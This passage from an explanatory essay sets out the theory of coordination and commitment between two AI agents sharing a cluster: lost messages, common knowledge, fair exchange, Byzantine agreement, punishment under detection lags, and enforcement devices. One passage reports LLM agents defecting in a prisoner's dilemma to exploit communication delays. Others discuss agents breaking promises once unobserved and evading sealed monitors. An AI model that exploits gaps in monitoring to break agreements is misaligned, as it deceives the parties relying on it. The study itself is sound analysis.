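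A can sometimes calculate such a limit. If B's job schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, A has at least a 5% chance of finding a problem by checking one requirement at random, provided A makes no mistake. No such calculation exists for a language model's opinion of an argument. The accuracy figures in the table can't replace it, because they are averages over provers that weren't trying to deceive anyone.

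## Can two agents conclude an agreement when messages may be lost?

If any message may be lost, no exchange of messages can guarantee that A and B will act at the same moment. A and B can still make a failure very unlikely, and many agreements don't need simultaneous action.

Suppose a new division of the cluster would suit both owners better than the old one. If both agents switch to it at noon, each owner gains 2. If only one switches, it sends its jobs to machines that the other still uses. The cluster gives priority to the jobs already there, so the owner of the agent that switched loses 3 and the other owner loses nothing. Neither agent has a reason to cheat, because each wants to switch if and only if the other does.

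Suppose agent A sends agent B the message "Let's switch at noon". B won't switch if the message doesn't arrive, so A wants a confirmation before it switches. B sends one, but B knows that A is waiting for it, so B wants to know that the confirmation arrived, and A has to confirm the confirmation. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem or the coordinated attack problem, after a story that Jim Gray told in 1978. In the story, two generals will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

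### Why no finite exchange is enough

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that the generals can't succeed. To apply it to the cluster, suppose some procedure sometimes leads both agents to switch and guarantees that neither ever switches alone. Take an exchange with the fewest delivered messages among those that end with both agents switching.

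1. The agent that sent the last of these messages doesn't know whether it arrived. It would therefore switch even if the message had gone missing.
2. The procedure guarantees that neither agent switches alone, so the other agent would also switch without that message. (It might ask where the message was, but its question could go missing too.)
3. Both agents would therefore switch in an exchange with one fewer message, which contradicts the choice of the shortest exchange.

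The only exception is an exchange in which no message arrives, but then B would switch without having heard of the plan. A procedure that prevents either agent from switching alone therefore also prevents them from switching together, even when every message arrives.

Halpern and Moses explain the failure by what the agents know about each other's knowledge. When A's proposal arrives, B knows about it. When B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. Each further message that arrives adds one more level of knowledge, and a fact is common knowledge only when all of the infinitely many levels hold. Halpern and Moses proved that two agents who are guaranteed to act together must have common knowledge that they are doing so, and that messages can't create common knowledge if delivery isn't guaranteed. If a message can take arbitrarily long, the agents also can never have common knowledge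 that it has arrived.

Some tasks need only a few levels. Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. If their father says aloud that somebody is muddy and then asks who can prove their own forehead is muddy, neither can answer the first time. From Bob's silence, Alice works out that he must see mud on her, and Bob reasons the same way about Alice. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out. A and B are like the children told privately, because a message reaches only one of them and its sender can't watch it arrive.

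### A chain of confirmations that persuades nobody

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long series of confirmations can be no better than sending no messages, though one might expect it to be nearly as good as common knowledge.

To adapt his game to the cluster, suppose the new division is useful in only 20% of periods, and only A can tell when. If it isn't useful, an agent that switches loses 3 whatever the other does. When it is useful, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a probability e of going missing, say 10%. The agents then decide whether to switch. We can work out what they do one step at a time:

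1. **B has received nothing.** Either the new division isn't useful or A's message went missing. The probability that it is useful is only 2.4%, so B stays.
2. **A has sent a message and received nothing back.** Either A's message went missing, which has probability e, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that A's own message went missing is therefore e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), or 0.526. In that case B has received nothing and stays. Even if B would switch in the other case, A could expect only 0.474 × 2 − 0.526 × 3 = −0.63 from switching, so A stays.
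3. **B has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more.** By the same calculation, the probability that B's confirmation went missing is 0.526. If it did, A is in the position of step 2 and stays, so B stays too.

The same argument applies to an agent that has received any number of messages. Once A has sent its first message, there is a 35% chance that at least ten messages will arrive. The agents still don't switch in that case, even though both know that the new division is useful, each knows that the other knows this, and so on for several levels.

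Making the connection more reliable doesn't help. At a loss rate of 0.1%, longer chains of messages become much more common, but every chain still ends when a message is lost, and an agent that hears nothing still puts the chance that its own last message was lost at just over 50%. *Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic timing of messages and for larger groups that meet publicly but never all together.

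The result depends on the payoffs. Each step holds because the loss from a lone switch, 3, exceeds the gain from a joint switch multiplied by 1 − e. If a joint switch brought 4 instead of 2, A's expected payoff from switching without a confirmation would be 0.474 × 4 − 0.526 × 3 = 0.32, if B switches as soon as it receives the first message. A would then switch, B could rely on that, and the chain of reasoning would not start.

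Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, objects that such models predict failure where coordinating would be rational. He argues for dropping the assumption that the agents have common knowledge of each other's rationality. After ten messages, the argument for staying works only if A is sure that B will reason through all the earlier steps, that B is sure A will, and so on. It seems strange for A to be sure of this. But A and B are programs, and their owners can more simply change the rules for sending messages.

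### Enough confidence instead of certainty

Suppose the owners turn off the automatic confirmations. A sends one message and switches, and B switches if it receives the message. A is 90% confident that B will switch, which is above the 60% at which A would break even with these payoffs (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3). If B receives the message, it knows that A will switch. Neither agent can do better by acting differently.

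In Rubinstein's game, A starts with the same 90% confidence and loses it only because it expects a reply that doesn't come. If the owners allow a fixed number of messages, n, both agents switch only when all n arrive. This happens 90% of the time with one message, 81% with two and 35% with ten. So each confirmation the agents wait for makes success less likely.

In game theory, an event is common p-belief if both agents believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that both do, and so on. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, credits Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, with showing that common p-belief is the right substitute for common knowledge for determining whether an equilibrium survives a little uncertainty about the payoffs.

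Monderer and Samet also found a way to check for common p-belief without going through infinitely many levels. They look for an event that both agents believe with probability at least p whenever it happens. With a single message, "A sent the proposal and B received it" is such an event for p = 0.9, because when it happens, A is 90% sure of it and B is certain. If the agents confirm every message endlessly, the same event doesn't qualify. When B's first confirmation is lost, the event has happened, but A gives it a probability of only 47%. Morris analyzes an information structure like the one in Rubinstein's game and shows that the relevant event is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, however far along the chain the agents are.

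Morris and Shin (1996) note in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. But A and B can come close enough for most purposes if A sends the proposal several times. If A sends three copies and each has an independent 10% chance of going missing, B misses all three only 0.1% of the time. A's expected gain from switching is then 1.995, almost the full 2.

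The rental company could also send the same notice to both agents. An agent that receives the notice would be 90% sure that the other received it too. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyzes a mediator that does this and finds that the players can coordinate if the loss rate is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs here, that limit is 40%.

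These calculations assume that losses are independent and that the agents know how often they happen. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern (2018) warns that such probabilities are often very hard to estimate, for example because messages get stuck in congested parts of a network. Congestion that stops one copy will probably also stop the next two, so A should send the copies hours apart or by different routes.

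### When an adversary chooses which messages go missing

Sending copies of a message doesn't help against an attacker who can cut the connection at will. If A always switches after sending its proposal, the attacker can block every copy and make A switch alone every time. A and B can do better by making their decision partly random, so that the attacker doesn't know which message matters.

Varghese and Lynch published such a method in 1996. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, give a new account of it. The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, and every message contains everything its sender knows:

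1. Before the first round, A picks a secret number k between 1 and R at random. It includes k in all its messages.
2. Each agent keeps track of its level, which starts at 0. When it learns that the other has reached some level, it raises its own to one more than that. The levels measure how deep the agents' knowledge of each other's knowledge goes.
3. After the last round, an agent switches if it knows that both want to, knows k, and has reached level k or higher.

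If every message arrives, both agents reach level R and switch. Even if some are lost, their levels never differ by more than one. Suppose R is 10 and the attacker cuts the connection when A is at level 7 and B is at level 6. Both switch if k is 6 or less, and neither does if k is 8 or more. They act differently only if k is 7, which has a probability of 1/10. The attacker can't improve on this without knowing k, so A and B have to encrypt their messages.

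In general, the chance of a lone switch is at most 1/R. Varghese and Lynch had proved that no method could get below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this lower bound to 1/R, so the method is the best possible. Their proof compares a series of possible exchanges, from one in which no message arrives to one in which all do. Across the series, A's probability of switching must rise from 0 to 1. An agent that can't tell two exchanges apart switches with the same probability in both. Within a single exchange, the two agents' probabilities can differ by at most the permitted chance of disagreement, ε. The series allows only R increases of at most ε each, so ε must be at least 1/R.

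Random losses are much easier to deal with. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, by Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, studies two agents that may start with different preferences and must settle on one. If the channel loses a share q of messages at random, and q is at most 1/2, the lowest achievable expected disagreement after r rounds is qʳ. To achieve this, the agents agree in advance which option wins if they differ, say keeping the old division. An agent that prefers to switch then gives way if it hears that the other prefers to keep. They fail only if this message is lost in every round.

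If the channel loses more than half of all messages, a rule that each agent adopts any different preference it receives works better. In a single round, the agents then disagree only if both messages arrive, so they swap preferences, or if neither arrives. At a loss rate of 80%, this happens 68% of the time, compared with 80% under the first rule.

The table compares the chance of failure under the two kinds of loss. The tasks differ slightly because Varghese and Lynch don't allow an agent to switch if the other doesn't want to.

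| Rounds | 10% of messages go missing at random | An attacker chooses which messages go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 100 | Negligible | 1% |

Against an attacker, A and B need 1,000 rounds to reduce the risk to 0.1%. At 20 minutes per round, that takes two weeks.

### The advantage of signing last

So far, A and B have wanted the same outcome. Signing a contract is harder because an agent may gain by stopping halfway. Suppose B is to rent 50 of A's machines next month for 100, and the contract binds both sides once each holds the other's signature. If A sends its signature first, B can hold A to the contract, but A can't yet hold B to it. B can then wait to see how the market price moves. B will complete the contract if the price rises to 120, gaining 20, and will walk away if it falls to 80. If the two prices are equally likely,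 this choice is worth 10 to B on average, at A's expense.

Even and Yacobi showed around 1980 that any fixed sequence of messages between the two parties leaves one of them able to enforce the contract before the other. Neither side can enforce it before the exchange and both can afterwards, so some message must be the first to give either side what it needs. That message informs only the agent that receives it, so the recipient can then enforce the contract and the sender can't. Splitting the signatures into many parts only changes which message this is.

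The same problem affects a coin toss over the channel. Suppose A and B toss for the newer machines. A sends a hash commitment to a random bit, B replies with its own bit, and A reveals the committed bit. A wins if the two match. A learns the result first, so if it has lost, it can stop replying and blame the connection. The owners could agree that silence counts as losing, but an honest A would lose whenever its last message went missing. Cleve proved in 1986 that if each side must settle on a result even when the other stops, one of them can shift the odds in any r-round toss by an amount on the order of 1/r.

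A and B can reduce the advantage of signing last in three ways.

**They can release their signatures gradually.** Each agent encrypts its signature with a 128-bit key, sends the ciphertext and proves that it contains a valid signature. They then take turns revealing one bit of their keys. If agent B stops after receiving one more bit than it has revealed, agent A needs about twice as many guesses as B to find the rest of the other's key. That is fair enough if their computers are equally fast. If B's are 1,000 times faster, B can stop when it needs another hour to find the rest of A's key, and A will need about 12 weeks to find the rest of B's. Gradual release is also slow, taking almost two days if each pair of bits takes 20 minutes.

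**The agents can set a deadline.** A can state that its offer lapses after one minute. If prices move randomly, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so B gains about a tenth as much from waiting one minute as from waiting 100 minutes. But a short deadline makes an honest acceptance more likely to arrive too late, and the agents may then disagree about whether they have a contract.

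**They can name an arbiter who steps in only if something goes wrong.** For example, the rental company could play this part:

1. A sends B a signed offer, which either A or the arbiter can turn into a full contract before noon.
2. B replies with its signature.
3. A sends its final signature.

If the last message doesn't arrive, B takes the offer and its own signature to the arbiter before noon. The arbiter certifies the contract and passes B's signature on to A, so B can't get a binding contract from the arbiter without becoming bound itself. If all goes well, the arbiter isn't involved. A still has to give B until noon to decide, and both agents need a working connection to the arbiter before the deadline. An arbiter also can't make either side keep a signed contract, which the next section covers.

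### Agreement in a group where some members lie

If the owners don't trust any single arbiter, they could appoint several servers run by different companies. The honest servers then have to agree, for example on whether B's request arrived before noon, even if other servers lie. This problem is called Byzantine agreement. Unlike the two generals, the honest servers can rely on their messages to each other arriving.

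Three servers can't reliably reach agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose server X tells Y that the request arrived in time but tells Z that it didn't. Y truthfully reports to Z what X said. Z now has two conflicting accounts and can't tell whether X gave different answers or Y is misreporting X's answer.

Four servers are enough when one may be lying. X sends its answer to the other three, they tell each other what they received, and each accepts the majority of its three answers. If X is the liar, the other three are honest, so they have the same three answers and reach the same conclusion. If one of the others is lying, the two honest servers each have X's true answer twice and the false one once, so both accept the true one.

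As Halpern explains, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that servers can reach agreement exactly when fewer than a third of them are faulty. If f servers may send false messages, agreement therefore requires at least 3f + 1 servers in total. Tolerating two faulty servers takes seven, and tolerating three takes ten.

Digital signatures remove this limit as long as messages arrive on time. If X signs its answers, Y can forward the signed original to Z. Two conflicting answers with X's signature prove that X lied, and Y can't forge an answer from X. Signatures don't help two agents on an unreliable connection, because signed messages can still be lost.

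Agreement may also take f + 1 rounds when up to f servers can be faulty, even if the only possible fault is a crash. If at most f servers can crash, at least one of the f + 1 rounds passes without a new crash. After that round, all surviving servers have the same information, because each passes on everything it has received. Halpern notes that to act simultaneously, the servers have to wait for all f + 1 rounds even if none of them crashes. Early crashes can shorten the wait. If three servers may crash and all three do so in the first round without sending anything, the others can rule out further crashes and finish after two rounds instead of four.

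All this assumes a limit on how late a message can be. Without one, a server that hasn't heard from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that in such an asynchronous network, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the servers will reach agreement if even one of them may crash. The others may wait forever for a silent server, but if they go ahead without it, it may still be running and have reached a different conclusion.

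Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways around this result: using randomness, assuming some limits on timing, adding a mechanism that detects failures, or using stronger means of synchronisation. With randomness, the servers sometimes toss coins to break a deadlock, and they reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as they like. For A and B's arbiters, the result mainly means that a decision may come late. The servers can follow a procedure that never produces two conflicting decisions but isn't guaranteed to finish by any particular time. A late decision may be useless, however, if the new division was supposed to start at noon.

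### Which terms need simultaneous action

Most of what A and B might agree on doesn't require them to act at the same moment. The table gives some examples.

| Term | Do A and B have to act together? | What a missing message can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent stays in its own half, as before | No | Nothing, since the old rule still applies |
| A clears 50 machines and B then moves in | No, only in the right order | The machines stand idle for a while |
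| B pays after A has cleared the machines | No, only in the right order | B pays late |
| Both start using a new, incompatible job scheduler | Yes | One agent's jobs fail |
| A and B exchange signatures or secrets | Yes | One agent can enforce the deal or use the secret, and the other can't |

The agents can often rewrite a term of the second kind as one of the first. In the original example, A and B wanted to switch to a new division of the machines at noon. Instead, each could clear the machines it is giving up and then report that they are free. The other starts using them only after receiving the report. If a report is lost, some machines sit idle until the next copy arrives, but no jobs collide. With one copy per minute and a loss rate of 10%, at least one of the first three copies arrives 99.9% of the time.

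Halpern and Moses show that even when agents cannot reach common knowledge, they can often reach the weaker states of knowledge they need for actions that happen eventually, or within a certain time of each other. If many agents have to act in a fixed order, waiting for each report can take a long time. Livshits and Moses (2023) found in *Probable Approximate Coordination* that a group can finish much faster if it accepts a small chance of acting in the wrong order.

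For the new job scheduler, the owners could run the old and new versions side by side for a day, so it doesn't matter who changes first. They could also let the rental company make the change for both once it has a signed request from each. If a request goes missing, the company does nothing and both agents stay with the old scheduler. An agent may not learn straight away whether the change has happened, but it can't end up using the new scheduler alone.

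## Does an agreement last after contact is lost?

An agreement can survive an interruption if both agents expect contact to resume and any breach to be discovered then. If contact never resumes, neither agent can punish the other, so the agreement depends on what they set up beforehand.

### How late the news of a breach can arrive

Suppose A can't recognise an intrusion from its own results and relies on usage records that arrive L periods late. If B breaks the agreement, A finds out L periods later and stops keeping it from then on. B values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, with d between 0 and 1.

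If B keeps the agreement, it earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. If B breaks it, it earns 5 for L periods and 1 from then on, which is worth 5(1 − dᴸ)/(1 − d) + dᴸ/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that B does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

3 ≥ 5 − 4dᴸ, which means dᴸ ≥ 1/2.

The table shows how patient B has to be. In the last column, A's half is worth 500 to B in the current period and all later periods are ordinary.

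| Detection lag L | Lowest d, ordinary periods | Lowest d, if breaking now brings 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The lag matters a lot in ordinary periods but very little when A's half is worth 500, because B then has to be extremely patient even if A responds at once.

B may also care less about the future because the arrangement might end for other reasons. If there is a 1% chance of that in each period, d can't be above 0.99, and the agreement holds only if the lag is at most 68 periods. If the lag is longer, A has to get the news sooner. Dividing time into shorter periods doesn't help, since the same delay then covers more of them.

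Language models can act on this incentive without being told about it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs like the cluster's. The agents could change their action every second for a minute, but each change took between 0 and 20 seconds to reach the other agent. The instructions were to maximise their own reward, and mentioned the delay without suggesting that they exploit it. With a delay of 5 seconds, one agent interpreted its opponent's lack of retaliation as patience and defected.

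Both models in the experiment, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperated less at moderate delays than with no delay. At 15 or 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered, which the formula doesn't predict. Nishimoto and colleagues explain that the agents, which were told to be agreeable, soon returned to cooperation after defecting, and that long delays left fewer chances for one retaliation to set off another. The length of the games may also have contributed, since one minute leaves time for only about two retaliations at a 20-second delay. There were only ten games for each delay, too few to conclude from this recovery that A would benefit from longer delays.

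### What a missing report means

Now suppose B sends A a report every period from a meter that B can't falsify. B can then hide a breach only by withholding the report. But the link also loses 10% of the reports B sends, so A can't tell whether a single missing report was withheld or lost.

If A starts with a 5% estimate that B has begun to break the agreement, one missing report raises it to 34%, and three in a row raise it to 98%. The 98% figure again depends on losses being independent, so A should first check whether the link is down.

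A could permanently stop complying as soon as a report goes missing, but then an agreement between two honest agents would last only ten periods on average. If A instead ignores missing reports, B can break the agreement every period and send nothing.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that demand is weak or that another firm is secretly producing more than its share. In their model, the firms respond to a very low price with a price war of fixed length, then cooperate again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand still causes price wars. The firms have to fight them even though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

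On the cluster, both agents could break the agreement for a fixed number of periods after each missing report. The table shows how much two honest agents would lose this way, and whether B would gain by cheating if d is 0.99.

| Response to a missing report | Average payoff per period if both are honest | Does B gain by cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Both break for 1 period | 2.82 | Yes |
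| Both break for 2 periods | 2.67 | No |
| Both break for 10 periods | 2 | No |
| Both break forever | Falls to 1 after the first lost report | No |

A breach gains B an extra 2 but raises the chance of punishment from 10% to 100%. If the punishment lasts two periods, B loses about 1.67 in each compared with its long-run average, so the higher risk lowers its expected payoff by about 3. If the punishment lasts one period, the higher risk lowers it by only about 1.64. Two periods are therefore enough to deter a breach, and a longer punishment mostly hurts honest agents.

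A more reliable link helps directly. If B sends three copies of each report and the link loses all three only 0.1% of the time, honest agents average 2.996 under the same two-period response.

People may find it hard to resume cooperating when a planned punishment ends. In a laboratory test of this theory, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that the players' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones. A and B can write the length of the punishment into their programs, so that neither has to decide when to resume cooperating.

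### Waiting until both sides have the news

Cartel members all see the same price, so they all know when a price war starts. On the cluster, only A knows that a report is missing. If A then stops complying and B doesn't know why, B may treat this as a breach and retaliate. A can send B a warning, but the warning may also be lost.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) showed that players can deal with late news by waiting before they respond. Suppose news takes up to nine periods to arrive. The players divide the periods into ten series, with periods 1, 11, 21 and so on in the first, periods 2, 12, 22 and so on in the second, and the rest following the same pattern. In each series, they respond only to what happened earlier in that series. By period 11, both players have the news from period 1, and it doesn't matter who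 got it first.

Within a series, the next period is ten periods away, so B gives it a weight of d¹⁰. The agreement holds if d¹⁰ is at least 1/2, the same condition as for a fixed lag of ten. A mistaken punishment also affects only one period in ten, because the other series continue as before. This works only if the reports are dated, since A must know which series a breach belongs to.

Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to delays with no upper limit and to news that never arrives, as long as news is rarely lost and the players are patient enough. If one player will probably never learn anything, the other has no reason to think beyond the present period. In one version of their model, the players send each other messages about what they have seen. They prove that the result holds in this version when messages arrive immediately or within a fixed time, but they don't know whether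 it holds when messages can take arbitrarily long.

In larger groups, how long players wait before punishing a breach depends on how fast news spreads. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), players who learn of a breach pass the news on and begin the punishment only after L periods, when everyone knows who is responsible.

### When contact never returns

Suppose the owners split the cluster and B's owner moves its half to a remote station that A will never hear from again. Each agent has promised to spend some of its computing time on projects that the other's owner values, and the payoffs are the same as before. A will never learn of a breach. As L grows, dᴸ approaches zero, so B does better by breaking its promise, however patient it is.

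If both agents know when contact will end, the agreement fails before then. Neither can punish a breach in the last period, so both will break the agreement then. A breach in the period before also goes unpunished, because both will break the agreement in the last period anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) classifies the ways AI systems could make binding promises. Some can't help at the station because they require somebody to hear about a breach. These include reputation, repeated dealings, and trust networks, in which A relies on B because an agent they both know vouches for B. If B were transparent enough for A to read its intentions, A could confirm before they part that B means to keep its word, but B could change its mind later.

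Leskelä also discusses delegation. B's owner could put the station under an agent that wants to keep the promise for its own sake. The agent would need no supervision, but A would have to verify the agent's goals, and the auditing experiments described earlier show how difficult that is. A may prefer something simpler that it can inspect before contact ends.

### Automatic devices

The simplest option is a machine that responds to events in a fixed way. Leskelä cites Soviet systems that could apparently launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Their simplicity would have made them credible, but the Soviet Union told hardly anyone about them.

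A device at the station could cut the power to B's machines if B stops running A's projects. A would have to inspect the device and see it installed before contact ends. The device would also need its own way to check what B is doing. If it treated a lack of messages from A as a breach, it would shut down an honest B as soon as the link failed for good.

Such devices fail when something happens that their designers didn't foresee. Leskelä notes that unusual weather, among other things, has nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. She also thinks simple devices suit threats better than trade, because a complicated contract won't fit into a few fixed rules.

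Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that AI could make these devices less crude. A country could authorize an AI system to retaliate in proportion to a breach, or to damage that same country if its government broke the deal. But the other side would then have to verify what the system does, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a more flexible design. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called an Airlock, and both parties use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the contract, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it is wrong.

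In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may spend up to 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. The contract doesn't need a rule for every possible booking. The agent chooses what to do and proves each time that it is staying within the limits.

An Airlock at the station could keep checking B's actions without contact with A. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even for a malicious agent, provided that the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does are correct. The Airlock will enforce even badly written terms. Once contact is lost, nobody can correct them, and B's owner has as long as it likes to attack the hardware.

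### Deposits

B's owner could also leave a deposit with a third party, which would return it only if B kept the agreement. The deposit has to exceed what B could gain by cheating. If A never responds, a breach brings B an extra 2 every period, which is worth 200 in total when d is 0.99. If an inspector at the station has a 50% chance of proving the breach, the deposit has to be at least 400, and more if the proof would come late.

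The deposit also has to be held where B can still get it back. If it stays on A's side, B has lost it no matter how B behaves, so the deposit gives B no reason to cooperate. If it goes to the station, its holder must be able to resist B's owner without outside help. A deposit is therefore more useful if A has lost contact with B but the third party hasn't.

The contract must also specify who gets the money if no news arrives. In the travel example, the Airlock holds 300 euros for the agency. It releases the money when the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, and returns it to the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass without that proof. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't avoid paying by becoming unreachable. But if the consulate's message about the visa went missing, the agency would have done the work and still not be paid.

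On the cluster, whether the owners returned the deposit to B or awarded it to A after a long silence, the recipient would have a reason to cut the link. The owners can reduce this problem by returning the deposit in small parts, one for each satisfactory report. But the amount at stake then shrinks over time, so the deposit deters B less towards the end.

Forethought also points out that a third party can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. If the station grew to a thousand times its original size, a deposit based on its original value would hardly matter.

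### A joint successor

A and B could hand their resources to an agent they build together, as described earlier. The agent would need a copy at each site to run both. The copies would start with the same goals, so neither would have a reason to cheat the other.

A and B would have to finish the handover while they could still watch each other. If B's owner secretly kept some computers at the station, A would never find out. No one on A's side could correct a flaw in the copy at the station, either. The copies may also diverge. If each software update carries a 0.5% risk that a copy stops honouring the original purpose, there is only a 37% chance that both copies still honour it after 100 updates each.

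Leskelä describes a more modest joint project, in which the agents stay separate but build an arbitrator to judge whether their promises are sincere. The arbitrator would have to remain much more capable than the agents as they grow, which could take more resources than the agreements are worth. For A and B, it would also have to judge B before the split, and its verdict might no longer apply after B changed.

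### An enforcer at each site

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting an enforcer wherever people settle in space. In its example, Earl on Earth promises to run hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible), and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy promises to run copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl can't tell whether Andy's computers are running copies of him or hedonium. Even if he could, news of a breach would take 2 million years to reach him, and he would have kept his side of the bargain all that time.

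With the cluster's payoffs, ordinary retaliation would work only if dᴸ ≥ 1/2. Andy would have to value each year at no more than about one part in 2.9 million less than the year before. That leaves almost no room for impatience, or for the possibility that one of them won't exist by the time of the retaliation.

Under the proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. It would be powerful enough to overrule anyone in the new colony, and would stop people from seizing others' property, causing suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that could destroy the universe. No further probe could leave the colony without a copy of it. People in different star systems, such as Earl and Andy, could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract. Each nightwatchman would then check the person in its own system without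 delay.

Most of the work has to happen before departure. People would have to agree on the rules, design the nightwatchman and make sure that it enforces only those rules. Forethought accepts that this may mean delaying expansion into space, and admits several drawbacks:

- **It could lock in bad rules.** Rules that are too broad and hard to change could prevent moral progress, but criminals could find ways around rules that are too narrow or easy to change.
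- **A shared bug could affect every colony.** Using different designs would help, but it would also make it more likely that at least one of them is flawed.
- **It requires extensive surveillance.** The nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow set of rules.

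The best number of designs depends on what a failure would do. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. Using one design leaves a 1% chance that every colony is unprotected. Using ten independent designs raises the chance of at least one flaw to about 10%, but leaves practically no chance that all ten are flawed. One design is therefore safer if a single failure could destroy everything, but ten are better if a failure would only let Andy cheat Earl, because most contracts would still hold.

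The rules may also change. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to send updates, for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new danger. An update from Earth would take 2 million years to reach Andromeda, so the two nightwatchmen could enforce different versions of a contract for that long. Anyone who could forge an update could take over every colony that accepted it. Earl and Andy could protect their contract by excluding it from updates, but then they couldn't correct a mistake in it.

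B's station would need something much simpler, such as a sealed controller that gives B's machines power only while they run the agreed share of A's projects. But the controller would have the same weakness as the Airlock, because B's owner has the hardware and A can't come to inspect it. The nightwatchman is supposed to avoid this weakness by being the most powerful thing in the colony, but A's owner would find it much harder to persuade B's owner to accept something that powerful.

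### Does a promise bind B's successor?

B may change while it is out of contact with A. Its owner may retrain it, replace it with a new model or let it learn from experience. Whether the new B has to keep the old promise depends on how the agreement identifies B.

If the agreement identifies a model by the hash of its weights, B's owner could end the agreement by changing a single weight. Qin, Luan and colleagues discuss this problem in *Governable Individuals* (2026) for robots that keep learning after delivery. A hash of the weights is out of date after the first update, and so is a behavioural test once the robot has learned something new. A name isn't reliable either, because a supplier can replace the model behind it.

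Qin and colleagues propose to identify a robot by a signed document that sets out its purpose, its powers, its prohibitions and who may update it. A program outside the robot's neural network checks every action against this document. The robot can learn anything within these limits, but only its operator can extend its powers, by signing a new version that everyone can see. Qin and colleagues disclose that they built the system they use as their example, and that its protection depends on the checking program classifying the effects of actions correctly.

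This would suit A well, because the limits apply to any model that B's owner installs. However, B's owner shouldn't be able to change the limits alone. If changes need signatures from both owners, neither can back out alone, but they can't change anything after contact ends. The owners could agree in advance on a few permitted changes, such as replacing broken machines.

A successor also has to know what its predecessor promised. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) recommends recording an agent's promises in a form that doesn't depend on the model, so that they survive an upgrade or the loss of the agent's working memory. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), agents always abandoned their plans when they lost access to their external record of them, and never did when they kept it. The experiment used a single game with at most three runs per condition, so this is weak evidence.

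The agent may not be running when it is due to act. *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that whether an agent can keep a promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" depends on whether it has a scheduler and a memory, and whether it ever runs again without a new message. Developers rarely tell the model these things. Before relying on B to do something after contact ends, A should check that something at B's end will start the job.

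The agreement should therefore bind B's owner and whoever later controls the machines, and the limits should be built into the machines. The owner's legal duty covers replacements and copies of B, but it can be enforced only while a court can reach the owner. The built-in limits work without a court, but they don't cover copies of B that run elsewhere.

### What the agreement should say about silence

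If contact may return, a good record of B's actions can make the agreement last. Suppose contact returns in each period with probability r, and A then gets a complete record of what B did. The detection lag L is then random, and the average value of dᴸ is rd/(1 − d + rd), which is at least 1/2 if r ≥ (1 − d)/d. With d = 0.99, B still has a reason to keep the agreement if the average interruption lasts 99 periods or fewer.

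For the cluster, the owners could include the following terms:

1. Every report has a number and a date, and B sends several copies by different routes. A can then tell which reports are missing.
2. After a missing report, A first tests the link. If A still has no report by a set deadline, both agents break the agreement for two periods and then return to it.
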